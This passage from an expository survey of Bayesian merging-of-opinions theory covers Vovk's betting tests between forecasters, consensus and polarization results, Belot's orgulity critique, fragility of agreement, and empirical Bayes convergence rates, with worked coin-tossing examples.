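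For strategies that involve chance, Sorin gives a new proof of a bound that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published in 1992. With 95% probability, the number of stages with a one-step error of at least 0.1 does not exceed a limit that depends only on the weight of the true strategy. For a weight of 1/1000, the constants in Sorin's proof give a limit of about 6 × 10¹⁵. The information bound is much tighter. It implies that the expected number of such stages is at most 345, so the probability of more than 6,900 is at most 5%.

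### Which processes can one forecaster learn?

No forecaster can learn every strategy. For any forecaster of heads and tails, there is a sequence in which each outcome is the one the forecaster thought less likely, so every one-step forecast is wrong by at least 1/2. The useful question is how large a set of processes a single prior can cover.

Noguchi's answer uses rules that sort all finite histories into finitely many classes. A process follows such a rule if its next-step probabilities are the same after any two histories in the same class. Independent tosses with a fixed bias need only one class, for example, and a process in which each toss depends on the previous two needs four. Noguchi proves that some prior achieves one-step merging with every process in a set exactly when a countable list of rules is enough to approximate all of them, to any accuracy, from some time on. A single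 prior can therefore achieve one-step merging with every process in which the next toss depends on a fixed number of previous tosses, whatever that number is. If the forecasts must cover the whole future, no prior can merge even with every fixed-bias coin.

In a game, though, the process each player is trying to learn includes other players who are also learning. *Impossibility of predicting* describes very simple games of incomplete information in which rational players almost never learn to predict one another, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. This casts doubt on how often players will have the compatible beliefs that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes, but it doesn't contradict the theorem.

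Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* proposes a still weaker standard, "almost weak merging", for beliefs that are not compatible in this sense. It requires forecasts of the near future to become accurate along a "full" sequence of times, meaning that the exceptions make up a vanishing share of all stages. The forecaster who errs on tosses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meets this standard but fails one-step merging. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for almost weak merging and shows that it holds whenever the forecaster's distribution is "diffused around" the true one. Roughly, this means that the prior gives positive probability to processes whose forecasts are close to the true ones. As with Barron's condition, the prior need not give positive probability to the true process itself, but occasional errors may continue indefinitely.

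### Betting against two forecasters

All these results assume a true process, or at least one forecaster's probabilities for the data. In a paper submitted in 2007, Vovk assumed neither. His test works like the bets against Ada and Ben, but it covers only the next observation. Two forecasters, F and G, each announce a distribution for it, and a separate bettor, who starts with one unit of money, bets against each of them. Neither the forecasters nor the observations need to follow any rule.

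Write f(x) and g(x) for the two forecast probabilities of an outcome x, and let

H = Σ √(f(x) g(x)),

which is 1 if the forecasts are identical and smaller if they differ. The bettor against F places bets that multiply the capital by √(g(x)/f(x))/H if x occurs. F must consider this fair, because the average of the multiplier under f is 1. The bettor against G uses √(f(x)/g(x))/H. The product of the two multipliers is 1/H², whatever the outcome.

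For example, suppose F always gives heads a probability of 0.30 and G always gives it 0.75. Then 1/H² is about 1.25, so the product of the two capitals grows by about a quarter at every toss. After 100 tosses, at least one bettor has turned one unit into 85,000 or more. This holds for every sequence of tosses, even one that someone chose to limit the bettors' winnings.

Let K be the capital of the bettor against F after n steps, L that of the bettor against G, and dᵢ the total variation distance between the forecasts at step i. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* gives the bound

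ln K + ln L ≥ d₁² + … + dₙ².

If neither bettor ever has more than 1,000 units, the forecasts are more than 0.1 apart on at most about 1,380 steps. The bound is the same for two forecasters who each give the true process a weight of 1/1000, but here it applies to the observed sequence rather than to an expected count. In 1984, Philip Dawid called the agreement of successful one-step forecasters "Jeffreys's law", after a remark by Harold Jeffreys whose meaning Dawid admitted he had distorted.

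Vovk also proves a partial converse. Suppose G gives positive probability to every event to which F does. If the sum of 1 − H over all steps is infinite, the two bettors can ensure that at least one of them becomes infinitely rich. If the sum is finite, the bettor against F can become infinitely rich whenever the bettor against G does. So if F's forecasts withstand every test, G's do so exactly when the sum is finite.

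As in Kakutani's theorem, it isn't enough for the difference between the forecasts to go to zero. Suppose F always gives heads probability 1/2 and G gives it 1/2 + 0.4/√i at toss i. The squared differences have an infinite sum, so at least one forecaster must eventually fail. But this can take a very long time, since the bound guarantees a product of the capitals of only about 10 after a million tosses.

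A stronger condition on the likelihood ratio also determines how fast a bettor can win. Suppose that for some constant c > 1 the ratio g(x)/f(x) lies between 1/c and c at every step. Let Dₙ be the sum over the first n steps of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of G's forecast from F's, and let

Eₙ = C √(n / ln ln n) × (max(ln K, 0) + ln ln n),

where C depends only on c. Vovk proves that the two bettors have a joint strategy which ensures that ln L ≥ Dₙ − Eₙ for every n ≥ 3. He also proves that the bettor against F has a strategy which ensures that ln L ≤ Dₙ + Eₙ for every n ≥ 3, however the other bettor plays. The bettors don't need to know c.

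If F is reliable, so that K stays bounded, ln L can therefore match the total divergence but not exceed it, to within an error of order √(n ln ln n). For example, if F always forecasts 0.65 and G always forecasts 0.60, the divergence is 0.0053 per toss. After 10,000 tosses, the logarithm of the capital against G can be about 53, give or take about 10.

### Random sequences and uncertain evidence

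These theorems grew out of the algorithmic theory of randomness. Roughly speaking, a sequence is random for a forecaster if no betting strategy from a broad class defined by computer programs makes a gambler infinitely rich against that forecaster. Dawid proved in 1985 that two computable forecasters come to agree on any sequence that is random for both. He used an older definition of randomness, based only on frequencies along selected subsequences, so the agreement he proved was correspondingly weak. Using the standard definition, Vovk proved in 1987 that a sequence random for F is also random for G exactly when the sum of 1 − H is finite. Akio Fujiwara later extended this result to a family of related divergences.

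Vovk sees two drawbacks in the algorithmic approach. It usually restricts observations to a finite or countable set of values. It also defines the degree of randomness of a finite sequence only up to an unknown constant, so it yields no explicit inequalities. The betting version avoids both problems, and its strategies are simple enough to carry out.

The result is less precise for forecasts of the infinite future. If two such forecasts differ, they differ noticeably over some finite number m of observations. The bettor in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* bets on the next m observations, waits for the outcome, and starts again if the forecasts still differ. Each round multiplies the geometric mean of the two capitals by at least a fixed factor. But m may be enormous, as it would be for Ada and Ben, so there is no limit on how long the bettor may have to wait.

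The same paper drops the assumption that the forecasters observe the data with certainty, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view that evidence need not be certain. The bettor then profits only from changes in the forecasters' prices. Two forecasters who disagree and never change their prices give the bettor no profit, so they can differ forever without discrediting themselves. Vovk shows that this cannot happen if the forecasts already agree enough to merge weakly. In that case, either they also merge in total variation or the bettor becomes infinitely rich against at least one of the forecasters.

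## The dispute over whether shared evidence must end disagreement, from 1990

Merging theorems are the usual reply to the complaint that subjective probability makes science a matter of personal opinion. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage called the merging of opinions "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'".

Schervish and Seidenfeld (1990), in *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*, set out to strengthen that reply. They started from Savage's 1954 result, which requires people to agree on which of a finite list of hypotheses have probability zero and on how probable each hypothesis makes the data. Critics have since objected that both conditions assume too much initial agreement.

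### Agreement across a whole community

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem compares two forecasters, but a scientific community has many. Even if every pair's forecasts eventually merge, some pairs might take far longer than others, so part of the community could still disagree at any given time. Schervish and Seidenfeld asked when the same amount of evidence is enough to bring every pair's forecasts close together.

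Suppose a community consists of the sceptic, the optimist and everyone whose distribution is a weighted average of theirs. Each member's updated forecast is still a weighted average of the sceptic's and the optimist's, but Bayes' rule shifts the weights toward whoever predicted the data better. Someone who starts with equal weights on the two has a weight of about 59/60 on the optimist after the 600 tosses, and forecasts heads with probability 0.6468. No two members' forecasts can differ by more than the sceptic's and the optimist's do, which is 0.011 for the next toss and 0.23 for the whole future.

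The same argument works for any finite number of mutually absolutely continuous distributions, together with all their weighted averages. Stewart and Nielsen call this uniform merging. With probability one, there is a stage after which every pair of these distributions is as close as desired.

The finite list is hard to do without. Suppose the community includes everyone with a beta prior. Two of its members have the priors Beta(1000, 8000) and Beta(8000, 1000), so they start with the same forecasts as the sceptic and the optimist but hold them a thousand times more firmly. Their forecasts of the next toss come within 0.01 of each other after 691,000 tosses instead of 691. Other members hold their forecasts even more firmly, so no number of tosses brings everyone's forecasts within 0.01 of each other. Schervish and Seidenfeld prove weaker forms of merging for sets that are compact in total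 variation, which is a weaker condition than having a finite list.

They also point out that the members don't have to follow Bayes' rule individually. At each stage, a member can adopt any opinion in the community's updated set, even one that started as somebody else's, and consensus still follows. Stewart and Nielsen doubt that this reveals much about Bayesian updating, because many kinds of sloppy updating also lead to convergence. For example, a forecaster whose probabilities after n observations are always within 1/n of the correct posterior also converges.

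### How much agreement the theorem presupposes

Absolute continuity is a kind of agreement, and critics ask why rational people should share it. In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman, who was sceptical of the enthusiasm for merging theorems, considered the possible answer that decisions about what has probability zero help to define a scientific community, so people who decide differently belong to different communities. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, object that this comes close to begging the question. If scientists count as a community only when their opinions satisfy the theorem's condition, then scientific communities satisfy it by definition.

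They also don't think that rationality requires absolute continuity. A rule requiring it would have to specify a distribution with respect to which everyone's opinions should be absolutely continuous. When there are uncountably many possibilities, there is no distribution with respect to which all others are absolutely continuous. Forbidding probabilities of zero doesn't help, because some events must have probability zero in such cases.

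Absolute continuity is also a poor measure of how much two people disagree. It fails in one direction if one person gives an event probability zero and another gives it one in a million, but it can hold in both directions if they give it 0.01 and 0.99. A defender could reply that scientists working on the same problem usually share a statistical model, which often ensures absolute continuity. Nielsen and Stewart answer that this is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

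Earman also distrusted the phrase "almost surely", which he called "a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept", because the actual sequence may be one of the exceptions.

Another objection is that the theorem gives no limit on how long agreement takes. The two stubborn forecasters satisfy absolute continuity in both directions, but their forecasts are still 0.73 apart after 600 tosses. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number delays agreement for as long as one likes. Limiting the delay therefore requires further assumptions about the priors, such as those in the later work on convergence rates.

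### Evidence that drives opinions apart

In a well-known 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues gave people with opposing views on the death penalty the same conflicting studies about whether it deters crime. Both sides became more confident of their original views. Nielsen and Stewart show that people who follow Bayes' rule can respond this way, contrary to two psychologists' claim that no imaginable standard of good reasoning would recommend it.

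In their example, two polling experts forecast an election. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party and candidates 3 and 4 to the other, and the experts give the four candidates these probabilities of winning:

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Both then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. The first expert's probability that candidate 1's party will win falls from 5/12 to 1/3, while the second expert's rises from 7/12 to 2/3. Neither has made a mistake. The first thinks the party nominated its weaker candidate, and the second thinks it nominated its stronger one. Opinions about a hypothesis move apart in this way exactly when the evidence lowers its probability for the person who already found it less probable and raises it for the other.

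The total variation distance between the two experts is 1/3 both before and after the primaries, so they disagree as much as before, but about a different question. Nielsen and Stewart show that with slightly different priors the total distance grows too, from 7/24 to 1/3. In both cases the election result will end the dispute.

Unlimited evidence need not end every disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart's Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law covers partial absolute continuity, where P and Q may disagree about which infinite sequences are possible, as long as every finite history possible for P is also possible for Q. P then expects the distance between their forecasts to go to either 0 (consensus) or 1 (polarization). P's probability of consensus is δ, the weight of the part of P that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

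To see both outcomes, suppose Clara gives probability 0.9 to Ben's uniform prior over a coin's bias and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair. Here Clara is P, Ben is Q, and δ is 0.9. The distance between their whole-future forecasts always equals Clara's current probability that the coin is exactly fair, because Ben always gives that hypothesis probability zero.

- **Consensus.** If the coin lands heads 386 times in 600 tosses, the distance falls from 0.1 to less than one in ten billion.
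- **Polarization.** If it lands heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, the distance rises to 0.90, and after 500,000 heads in a million tosses it is 0.99.

But in both of the polarized cases, Clara and Ben give heads on the next toss the same probability, 1/2. They are polarized only over whether the bias is exactly 1/2 or very close to it. Polarization can also matter in practice. Suppose one forecaster is certain of a bias of 0.30, and another gives probability 1/2 each to 0.30 and 0.75. If the coin's bias is 0.75, the second forecaster will learn it while the first keeps forecasting 0.30. The law doesn't distinguish between these cases, so we can't determine from it alone whether two polarized people will ever have anything to bet about.

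Nielsen and Stewart conclude that a Bayesian must either give up the idea that good scientific method must resolve disagreements through shared evidence, or restrict the permissible priors much more than coherence does. The best-known restriction is that people should match their probabilities to any objective chances they know, but Nielsen and Stewart don't think this would be enough. Known chances usually settle only a small part of a person's opinions, so absolute continuity can still easily fail.

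### Certain of success

Forecasters who all converge to the truth also come to agree with one another, so defenders of subjective probability often cite convergence theorems together with merging theorems. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that the convergence theorems are an embarrassment to Bayesians, because they imply that a Bayesian must be certain of eventually reaching the truth, even about questions for which every method fails on a great many sequences.

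In Belot's central example, a forecaster sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence eventually repeats, as the binary expansion of a rational number does. Any finite string of digits can begin a sequence that eventually repeats or one that doesn't. Belot counts the forecaster as successful if their probability of repetition eventually stays at 1/2 or above when the sequence repeats, and below 1/2 when it doesn't.

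He calls a prior open-minded if, after any finite string of digits, more digits could push the probability that the sequence repeats to either side of 1/2. One such prior gives probability 1/2 to fair coin tosses, which are certain not to repeat. It divides the other half among the repeating sequences, giving 90% of that half to the first on a list, 9% to the second, 0.9% to the third, and so on.

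An adversary can make this forecaster switch forever between favoring repetition and favoring coin tossing. If the sequence of all zeros is first on the list, ten zeros raise the probability of repetition above 0.998. The adversary then shows a one, and after that always shows the digit that rules out the most probable repeating sequence left. Each such digit divides the probability of the observed digits by at least ten under the repeating half and by only two under the coin-tossing half. After the one and at most four more digits, the probability of repetition is below 1/2. The adversary can then follow some repeating sequence until the probability rises again, and repeat the cycle.

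For any open-minded prior, the sequences that don't cause endless switching form a meagre set, so failure is typical in the topological sense. Priors that aren't open-minded also fail on infinitely many sequences. But every prior gives probability zero to the sequences on which it fails. Belot grants that other methods fail in the same way, but he objects that a Bayesian who knows all this must still give failure probability zero.

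Belot argues that the failures can't be dismissed as far-fetched sceptical scenarios, like being deceived by a demon. Observation could never expose a sceptical scenario, whereas here the digits eventually rule out every false sequence. He also argues that rational people can have open-minded priors for such problems. His example is a second-by-second record of which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet. If the motion might be chaotic or might follow a very complicated cycle, it seems unreasonable to demand that some finite record settle the question for good.

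Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, object to Belot's use of topology. The sequences in which the share of ones keeps swinging between near 0 and near 1 also form a topologically large set (its complement is meagre). Anyone who took topologically large sets to be probable would have to expect observed frequencies never to settle down, and that opinion is not modest. They propose to judge modesty by whether rival opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve disputes. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that this attributes to Belot stronger conditions than he endorses. They give what they consider a better version of his argument, then answer it by extending an idea of Adam Elga's.

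In 2016, Elga suggested giving up countable additivity to allow for humility. The forecaster who thought that a coin might start landing only tails, but could say nothing about when, is for example certain that they will never find out whether the change will come. No countably additive prior allows this certainty about a question that the full sequence answers.

But the Blackwell–Dubins conclusion fails for this same humble forecaster. Elga denies that dropping countable additivity makes Bayesianism any more open to the charge of subjectivity. Still, a Bayesian who adopts such a prior can't also use the merging theorem to show that the choice of prior will stop mattering. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot again argues that Bayesians must rule out humility about some problems. He also criticises the view that good methods are those guaranteed to reach the truth.

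### Disagreement about a hidden state

So far the disputed questions have all been about the sequence of observations itself. But people often care about something behind the observations, and they may still disagree about it even when they agree perfectly about the data. In Belot's simple example, someone has to infer from a record of tosses whether a coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The record may reveal the coin's bias, but if the bias is unrelated to the denomination, no one's opinion about the denomination changes.

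Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that something similar can happen when the data seem highly informative. They drop Savage's condition that people agree on how probable each hypothesis makes the data. Each person has a prior over the hidden state and is slightly unsure how the signals depend on it.

Suppose a policy either works or fails, and each new study of it reports success or failure. Dora starts with probability 1/3 that the policy works, and Emil starts with 2/3. Dora is 99% confident that the studies are right between 69.5% and 70.5% of the time, while Emil is 99% confident that they are right between 71.5% and 72.5% of the time. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all accuracies from 0 to 100%.

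Suppose that, in the long run, 70% of the studies report success. Either the policy works and the studies are right 70% of the time, or it fails and they are right only 30% of the time. Only the first explanation fits Dora's main hypothesis about the studies' accuracy, so for her the evidence favours that explanation by about 9,900 to 1, and she becomes almost certain that the policy works. Neither explanation fits Emil's main hypothesis, so he concludes that he was wrong about the studies' accuracy. He finds the two explanations equally good, and his probability that the policy works stays at 2/3. If 72% of the studies had reported success, Emil would have become almost certain that the policy works, and Dora would have stayed at 1/3.

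Before seeing any studies, each of them is about 99% sure of learning the truth and about 99% sure that the other won't. Making the remaining 1% smaller only makes them surer of both. This holds however close their two accuracy figures are, as long as each person's range is narrow enough to exclude the other's figure.

This is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Dora and Emil both think any long-run share of positive studies is possible, so their distributions over the studies are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and their forecasts of future studies merge. In the first case, both end up forecasting a positive result with probability 0.70. They would agree on the price of a bet on the next study, but not on whether to adopt the policy. The Consensus-or-Polarization Law doesn't apply to their dispute because it assumes the observations eventually settle every question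 at issue.

Acemoglu and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that people start to doubt the source of their data when the data don't fit their model. For example, an inspector who found radioactive residue at three sites might conclude that a country has a secret weapons programme, but would suspect a faulty instrument if the residue turned up everywhere. People who were certain that the studies are right exactly 70% of the time would have no such doubts. If 90% of the studies reported success, they would attribute the excess to chance, however many studies there were, and go on forecasting 70%.

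A little uncertainty doesn't always have such large effects. In one of their main examples, disagreement disappears as the uncertainty shrinks if the uncertainty has a thin-tailed distribution, like the normal, but persists if the distribution is heavy-tailed, like the Pareto. They prove that even where disagreement persists, opinions can first come close and stay close for a long time. The early data give only a rough idea of the frequencies, which both people interpret in the same way. Their opinions move apart again once the data are precise enough for the small differences between their models to matter.

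### Uncertain evidence

Bayes' rule assumes that people become certain of what they observe. Richard Jeffrey's alternative covers cases such as a glimpse of a coin in poor light. If the possible observations are E₁, E₂ and so on, and the glimpse changes their probabilities to new values, the new probability of any event A is

P_new(A) = P(A | E₁) P_new(E₁) + P(A | E₂) P_new(E₂) + …

The glimpse doesn't change the conditional probabilities P(A | E). Suppose the sceptic and the optimist both become 80% sure that the first toss was heads. The sceptic would give the next toss a 0.2 probability of heads if the first was certainly heads and 0.1 if it was certainly tails, so the sceptic's new forecast is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. The optimist's new forecast is 0.88.

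Whether such forecasters merge depends on what it means for them to share evidence. In *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, Huttegger (2015) extends the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to "hard" evidence, which gives both people the same new probabilities for the possible observations, as in this example. Stewart and Nielsen set out the other conditions. Q must again be absolutely continuous with respect to P. Updating must never give substantial probability to events that were originally almost impossible under Q, and the forecasters' future probabilities for the observations must on average equal their present ones. The opinions then merge, but they needn't approach certainty. For example, both people might settle permanently on a probability of 0.8 that the first toss was heads.

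Huttegger also shows that merging can fail for "soft" evidence, which multiplies each person's odds by the same factor. Suppose the sceptic and the optimist study a series of blurred photographs of the first toss. The first photograph multiplies the odds of heads by 4, the second by 2, the third by √2, and so on, each factor being the square root of the one before. Together they can multiply the odds by at most 16. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:8 toward 2:1, and the optimist's rise from 8:1 toward 128:1. Their probabilities that the toss was heads approach 0.67 and 0.99, so the photographs never bring them to agreement. Hard evidence avoids this problem because the two people already agree on how probable each observation is, which is much of what they needed to agree about.

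### Opinions that are sets of probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians think that a single number often overstates how definite a person's opinion is, so they represent the opinion by a set of distributions, which gives an event a range of probabilities. The sceptic, the optimist and everyone in between can then represent one undecided person, whose probability of heads ranges from 1/9 to 8/9 before the run of 600 tosses and from 0.6355 to 0.6470 after it.

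Schervish and Seidenfeld's theorem guarantees that the range narrows in this way, for every event at once, if the set consists of weighted averages of finitely many mutually absolutely continuous distributions. Stewart and Nielsen prove the same for Jeffrey's rule under Huttegger's conditions. They connect the result with Isaac Levi's view that a group should start from what its members agree on and suspend judgment about the rest, by adopting the set of all weighted averages of their opinions. This set may span a wide range of probabilities at first, but shared evidence can narrow the range without anyone having to concede at the outset.

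The range can also widen as evidence arrives. Suppose a person uses two probability distributions, one giving claim G a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9, and that a fair coin toss is independent of G under both. Let M be the event that the coin lands heads and G is true, or that it lands tails and G is false. Before the toss, M has probability 1/2 under both distributions. If the coin lands heads, M is true exactly when G is, so its probability becomes 0.1 under the first distribution and 0.9 under the second. If it lands tails, these two values are swapped. Either result makes the person less definite about M, an effect called dilation. Some critics think dilation counts against using sets of probabilities at all. Nielsen and Stewart point out that if the two distributions belong to two different people, the same toss turns complete agreement about M into wide disagreement.

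Whether the range narrows, and how fast, depends on how wide a set of priors the person allows at the start. Someone who allows every beta prior begins with a probability of heads that ranges from 0 to 1, and that range is the same after a million tosses.

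## How fast forecasts from different priors converge, 2014 to 2026

Many statisticians use the data to pick a single prior rather than keep a wide set of them, a practice called empirical Bayes. Suppose an analyst is open to any prior of the form Beta(λ, 9 − λ) for the bias of a coin, with λ between 0 and 9. The sceptic's prior has λ = 1 and the optimist's has λ = 8. The analyst finds the value of λ that best fits the observed tosses, then applies Bayes' rule to the same tosses as though that prior had been the starting point. To find out which Bayesian the analyst ends up resembling, one has to know how fast forecasts from different priors converge, as well as that they do.

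### Choosing a prior after seeing the data

A number such as λ, which sets the shape of the prior, is a hyperparameter. The usual way to choose it is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that a forecaster with that prior gives to all the data together:

m_λ(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p_θ(x₁, …, xₙ) π_λ(θ) dθ.

Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, point out that the log marginal likelihood can be computed by adding up the log probability that the forecaster gave each observation just before it arrived. An analyst using empirical Bayes therefore chooses the prior whose one-step forecasts would have had the highest total. In the simulated run of 600 tosses with 386 heads, the best λ is about 5.65, and the analyst forecasts heads with probability 0.643.

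An obvious objection is that a prior should describe opinion before the data, and this analyst uses the tosses twice. Rizzelli and colleagues grant that the Bayesian case for the method isn't rigorous, and they don't recommend it over the fully Bayesian alternative, which is to put a second prior on λ and average over it. They study it because it is so common, often for computational reasons. (In an older sense, due to Herbert Robbins, "empirical Bayes" refers to many parallel experiments whose parameters vary from one to the next. With a single coin there is no true prior to estimate.)

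An empirical Bayes analyst's prior changes with the data, so the analyst's successive forecasts don't come from any one distribution over sequences, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply. But Petrone and colleagues (2014) pointed out that every Bayesian can still be certain of merging weakly with the analyst exactly when the empirical Bayes posterior is consistent at every parameter value.

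Schwartz's divergence condition guarantees weak consistency for a fixed prior, but Petrone and colleagues show that it isn't enough for empirical Bayes. Their counterexample uses a model that R. R. Bahadur published in 1958. The parameter is a positive integer k, and each k gives a density on the interval from 0 to 1. The density is constant except on one short stretch, where it follows the steep curve exp(1/x²). This stretch is closer to 0 for larger k. Because k takes only countably many values, Doob's theorem implies that any prior giving every k positive probability is consistent. But whatever the true value, the k with the highest likelihood grows without limit as the data accumulate, because the spike of some large k always fits the smallest observations best. If the family includes priors concentrated as tightly as one likes on any single integer, empirical Bayes gives the k with the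 highest likelihood probability one.

### Why smooth priors stop mattering

For models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem usually gives a much stronger kind of agreement. It uses the Fisher information I(θ), which measures how sharply one observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, I(θ) is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), or about 4.4 at θ = 0.65.

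Suppose the data come from a fixed θ₀, the likelihood is a smooth function of θ, and the data can distinguish θ₀ from other values. Let θ̂ₙ be the maximum likelihood estimate, which for a coin is the observed share of heads. If the prior density is positive and continuous at θ₀, the total variation distance between the posterior and the normal distribution with mean θ̂ₙ and variance 1/(nI(θ₀)) goes to zero in probability.

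The logarithm of the likelihood is close to a parabola near its peak, so the likelihood is close to a normal curve with standard deviation 1/√(nI). Bayes' rule multiplies this curve by the prior density. When n is large, the curve is so narrow that the prior density is almost constant across it, and a constant factor cancels when the posterior is rescaled. After 600 tosses of the 0.65-coin, the standard deviation is about 0.019, and the sceptic's prior density still falls by a third between 0.65 and one standard deviation above it. After a million tosses, the density falls by only 1% over one standard deviation.

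The normal distribution is the same for any two such priors, as it was for the sceptic and the optimist, so their posteriors merge in total variation. This result requires the prior to have a positive density at the truth, so it excludes the half-range forecaster, whose density at 0.65 is zero, and Ada, whose prior has no density.

Petrone and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the empirical Bayes posterior also merges with the posteriors of Bayesians who start from different priors, such as a sceptic and an optimist. Because it merges with all of them, merging can't show which of them is the empirical Bayes analyst's closest counterpart. To identify that counterpart, one has to compare the differences that remain at each sample size n.

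### Posteriors at rate 1/√n, forecasts at rate 1/n

Rizzelli and colleagues, in the version of their paper from April 2026, calculate the leading term of those differences. For two priors, let Δ be the difference at θ₀ between the slopes of their log densities. With a single parameter and I = I(θ₀), their results in terms of total variation distance are:

distance between posteriors ≈ |Δ| / √(2πnI)

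distance between one-step forecasts ≈ (|Δ| / (nI)) × ½ ∫ |∂p_θ(y)/∂θ| dy,

where the derivative is taken at θ₀. (They use a norm that is twice the total variation distance, and cover several parameters by replacing Δ²/I with a matrix product.)

Both formulas describe the effect of a small sideways shift. On the narrow range where the likelihood is concentrated, a smooth prior density is close to an exponential curve. Multiplying a normal curve by an exponential keeps its shape but shifts it sideways by the exponential's log-slope times the normal curve's variance. The variance here is 1/(nI), so the centres of the two posteriors are |Δ|/(nI) apart. Rescaling removes the effect of each prior's height at θ₀. The likelihood is also slightly skewed, which distorts the posteriors by an amount of order 1/√n, but this distortion is the same in both and cancels when they are compared.

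The distance between the posteriors depends on this shift relative to their width. The shift is |Δ|/(nI) and the standard deviation is 1/√(nI), so the posteriors are |Δ|/√(nI) standard deviations apart. Two normal curves of equal width that are a small fraction r of a standard deviation apart have a total variation distance of about r/√(2π). Substituting r = |Δ|/√(nI) gives a distance of about |Δ|/√(2πnI).

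A shift in the posterior's centre changes the one-step forecast in proportion, because the forecast averages the model's probability for an outcome over the posterior, and near θ₀ that probability changes almost linearly with θ. (The posterior's width also affects the forecast, but equally for both forecasters, to this order.) The two posteriors after 600 tosses show where the extra factor of 1/√n comes from. Moving 23% of the sceptic's posterior probability to the right by an average of 0.049 would turn it into the optimist's posterior. This would raise the forecast probability of heads by the product of the two numbers, about 0.0115. The fraction moved and the average distance each shrink like 1/√n, so their product shrinks like 1/n.

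The coin lets us check both formulas. The log density of the sceptic's prior has slope −7/(1 − θ), and the optimist's has slope 7/θ, so

Δ = 7/θ + 7/(1 − θ) = 7/(θ(1 − θ)).

Since I = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), the shift is 7/n. The distance between the posteriors is approximately 7/√(2πnθ(1 − θ)), which is 5.85/√n at θ = 0.65. For n = 600 this gives 0.239, close to the exact value of 0.233 that QuantEcon computes for the simulated run. For the forecasts, the derivative with respect to θ is 1 for the probability of heads and −1 for the probability of tails. Half the sum of their absolute values is 1, so the predicted gap between the forecasts is 7/n. The exact gap is 7/(n + 9). At 600 tosses the predicted gap is 0.0117 and the exact gap is 0.0115.

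The two forecasts get close to each other much sooner than they get close to the true probability of heads, 0.65. The share of heads in n tosses typically differs from 0.65 by about √(0.65 × 0.35/n), and both forecasts are off by roughly the same amount. After 10,000 tosses, the forecasts are 0.0007 apart, but each is typically off by about 0.005.

The rates hold for every pair of smooth, positive priors, but the constants can be arbitrarily large. For the two stubborn forecasters with priors Beta(1000, 8000) and Beta(8000, 1000), Δ is a thousand times larger. The predicted forecast gap of 7,000/n is then 11.7 after 600 tosses, even though the gap can't exceed 1. The exact gap is 7,000/(n + 9,000), so 7,000/n is a good approximation only when n is well above 9,000.

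The true value θ also matters, since the constant 7/√(2πθ(1 − θ)) is 5.85 at θ = 0.65 but 28 at θ = 0.01. QuantEcon averages the distance over coins drawn from the sceptic's prior, which favours small values of θ, and finds that the average slowly approaches 14.7/√n. The exact average is 70% of 14.7/√n after 500 tosses and 92% after 10,000.

Convergence is faster than this for some pairs of priors. A uniform prior and Beta(14, 8), whose density peaks at 0.65, both have slope zero at 0.65, so Δ is zero for the 0.65-coin. Their posteriors approach each other faster than 1/√n and their forecasts faster than 1/n, even though one forecaster started with no preference among the biases and the other with a fairly definite view.

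### The prior that empirical Bayes tracks

The finer scale makes it possible to say which Bayesian the empirical Bayes analyst resembles. For large n, the marginal likelihood is approximately

m_λ(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ π_λ(θ₀) × Cₙ,

where Cₙ depends on the data but not on λ. Maximising the marginal likelihood therefore comes close to maximising π_λ(θ₀), the prior density at the true value, even though the analyst doesn't know that value. Petrone and colleagues call the maximising λ the oracle value. They prove that the analyst's choice converges to it if the largest attainable density at θ₀ is finite and some regularity conditions hold.

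In the family Beta(λ, 9 − λ), the oracle value of λ for the 0.65-coin is about 5.71. The prior with this value has density 2.45 at 0.65, compared with 0.39 for the optimist's prior and 0.005 for the sceptic's. After 600 tosses, the analyst's choice of 5.65 is already close to the oracle value.

Rizzelli and colleagues prove that the distance between the empirical Bayes and oracle posteriors shrinks faster than 1/√n, and that the distance between their one-step forecasts shrinks faster than 1/n. Every prior in the family whose log-slope at θ₀ differs from the oracle prior's gives a posterior and forecasts that stay further from the oracle's. The table uses the leading-term formula for the posteriors to compare the analyst with three Bayesians after the 600 tosses.

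| Compared with | Gap between one-step forecasts | Distance between posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0076 | 0.16 |
| Optimist | 0.0039 | 0.08 |
| Oracle prior | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

By the same argument, a region with 95% probability under the analyst's posterior also has 95% probability under the oracle posterior, with an error smaller than 1/√n. The normal distribution in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem is usually a cruder approximation, because it leaves out the slope of the prior and the asymmetry of the likelihood.

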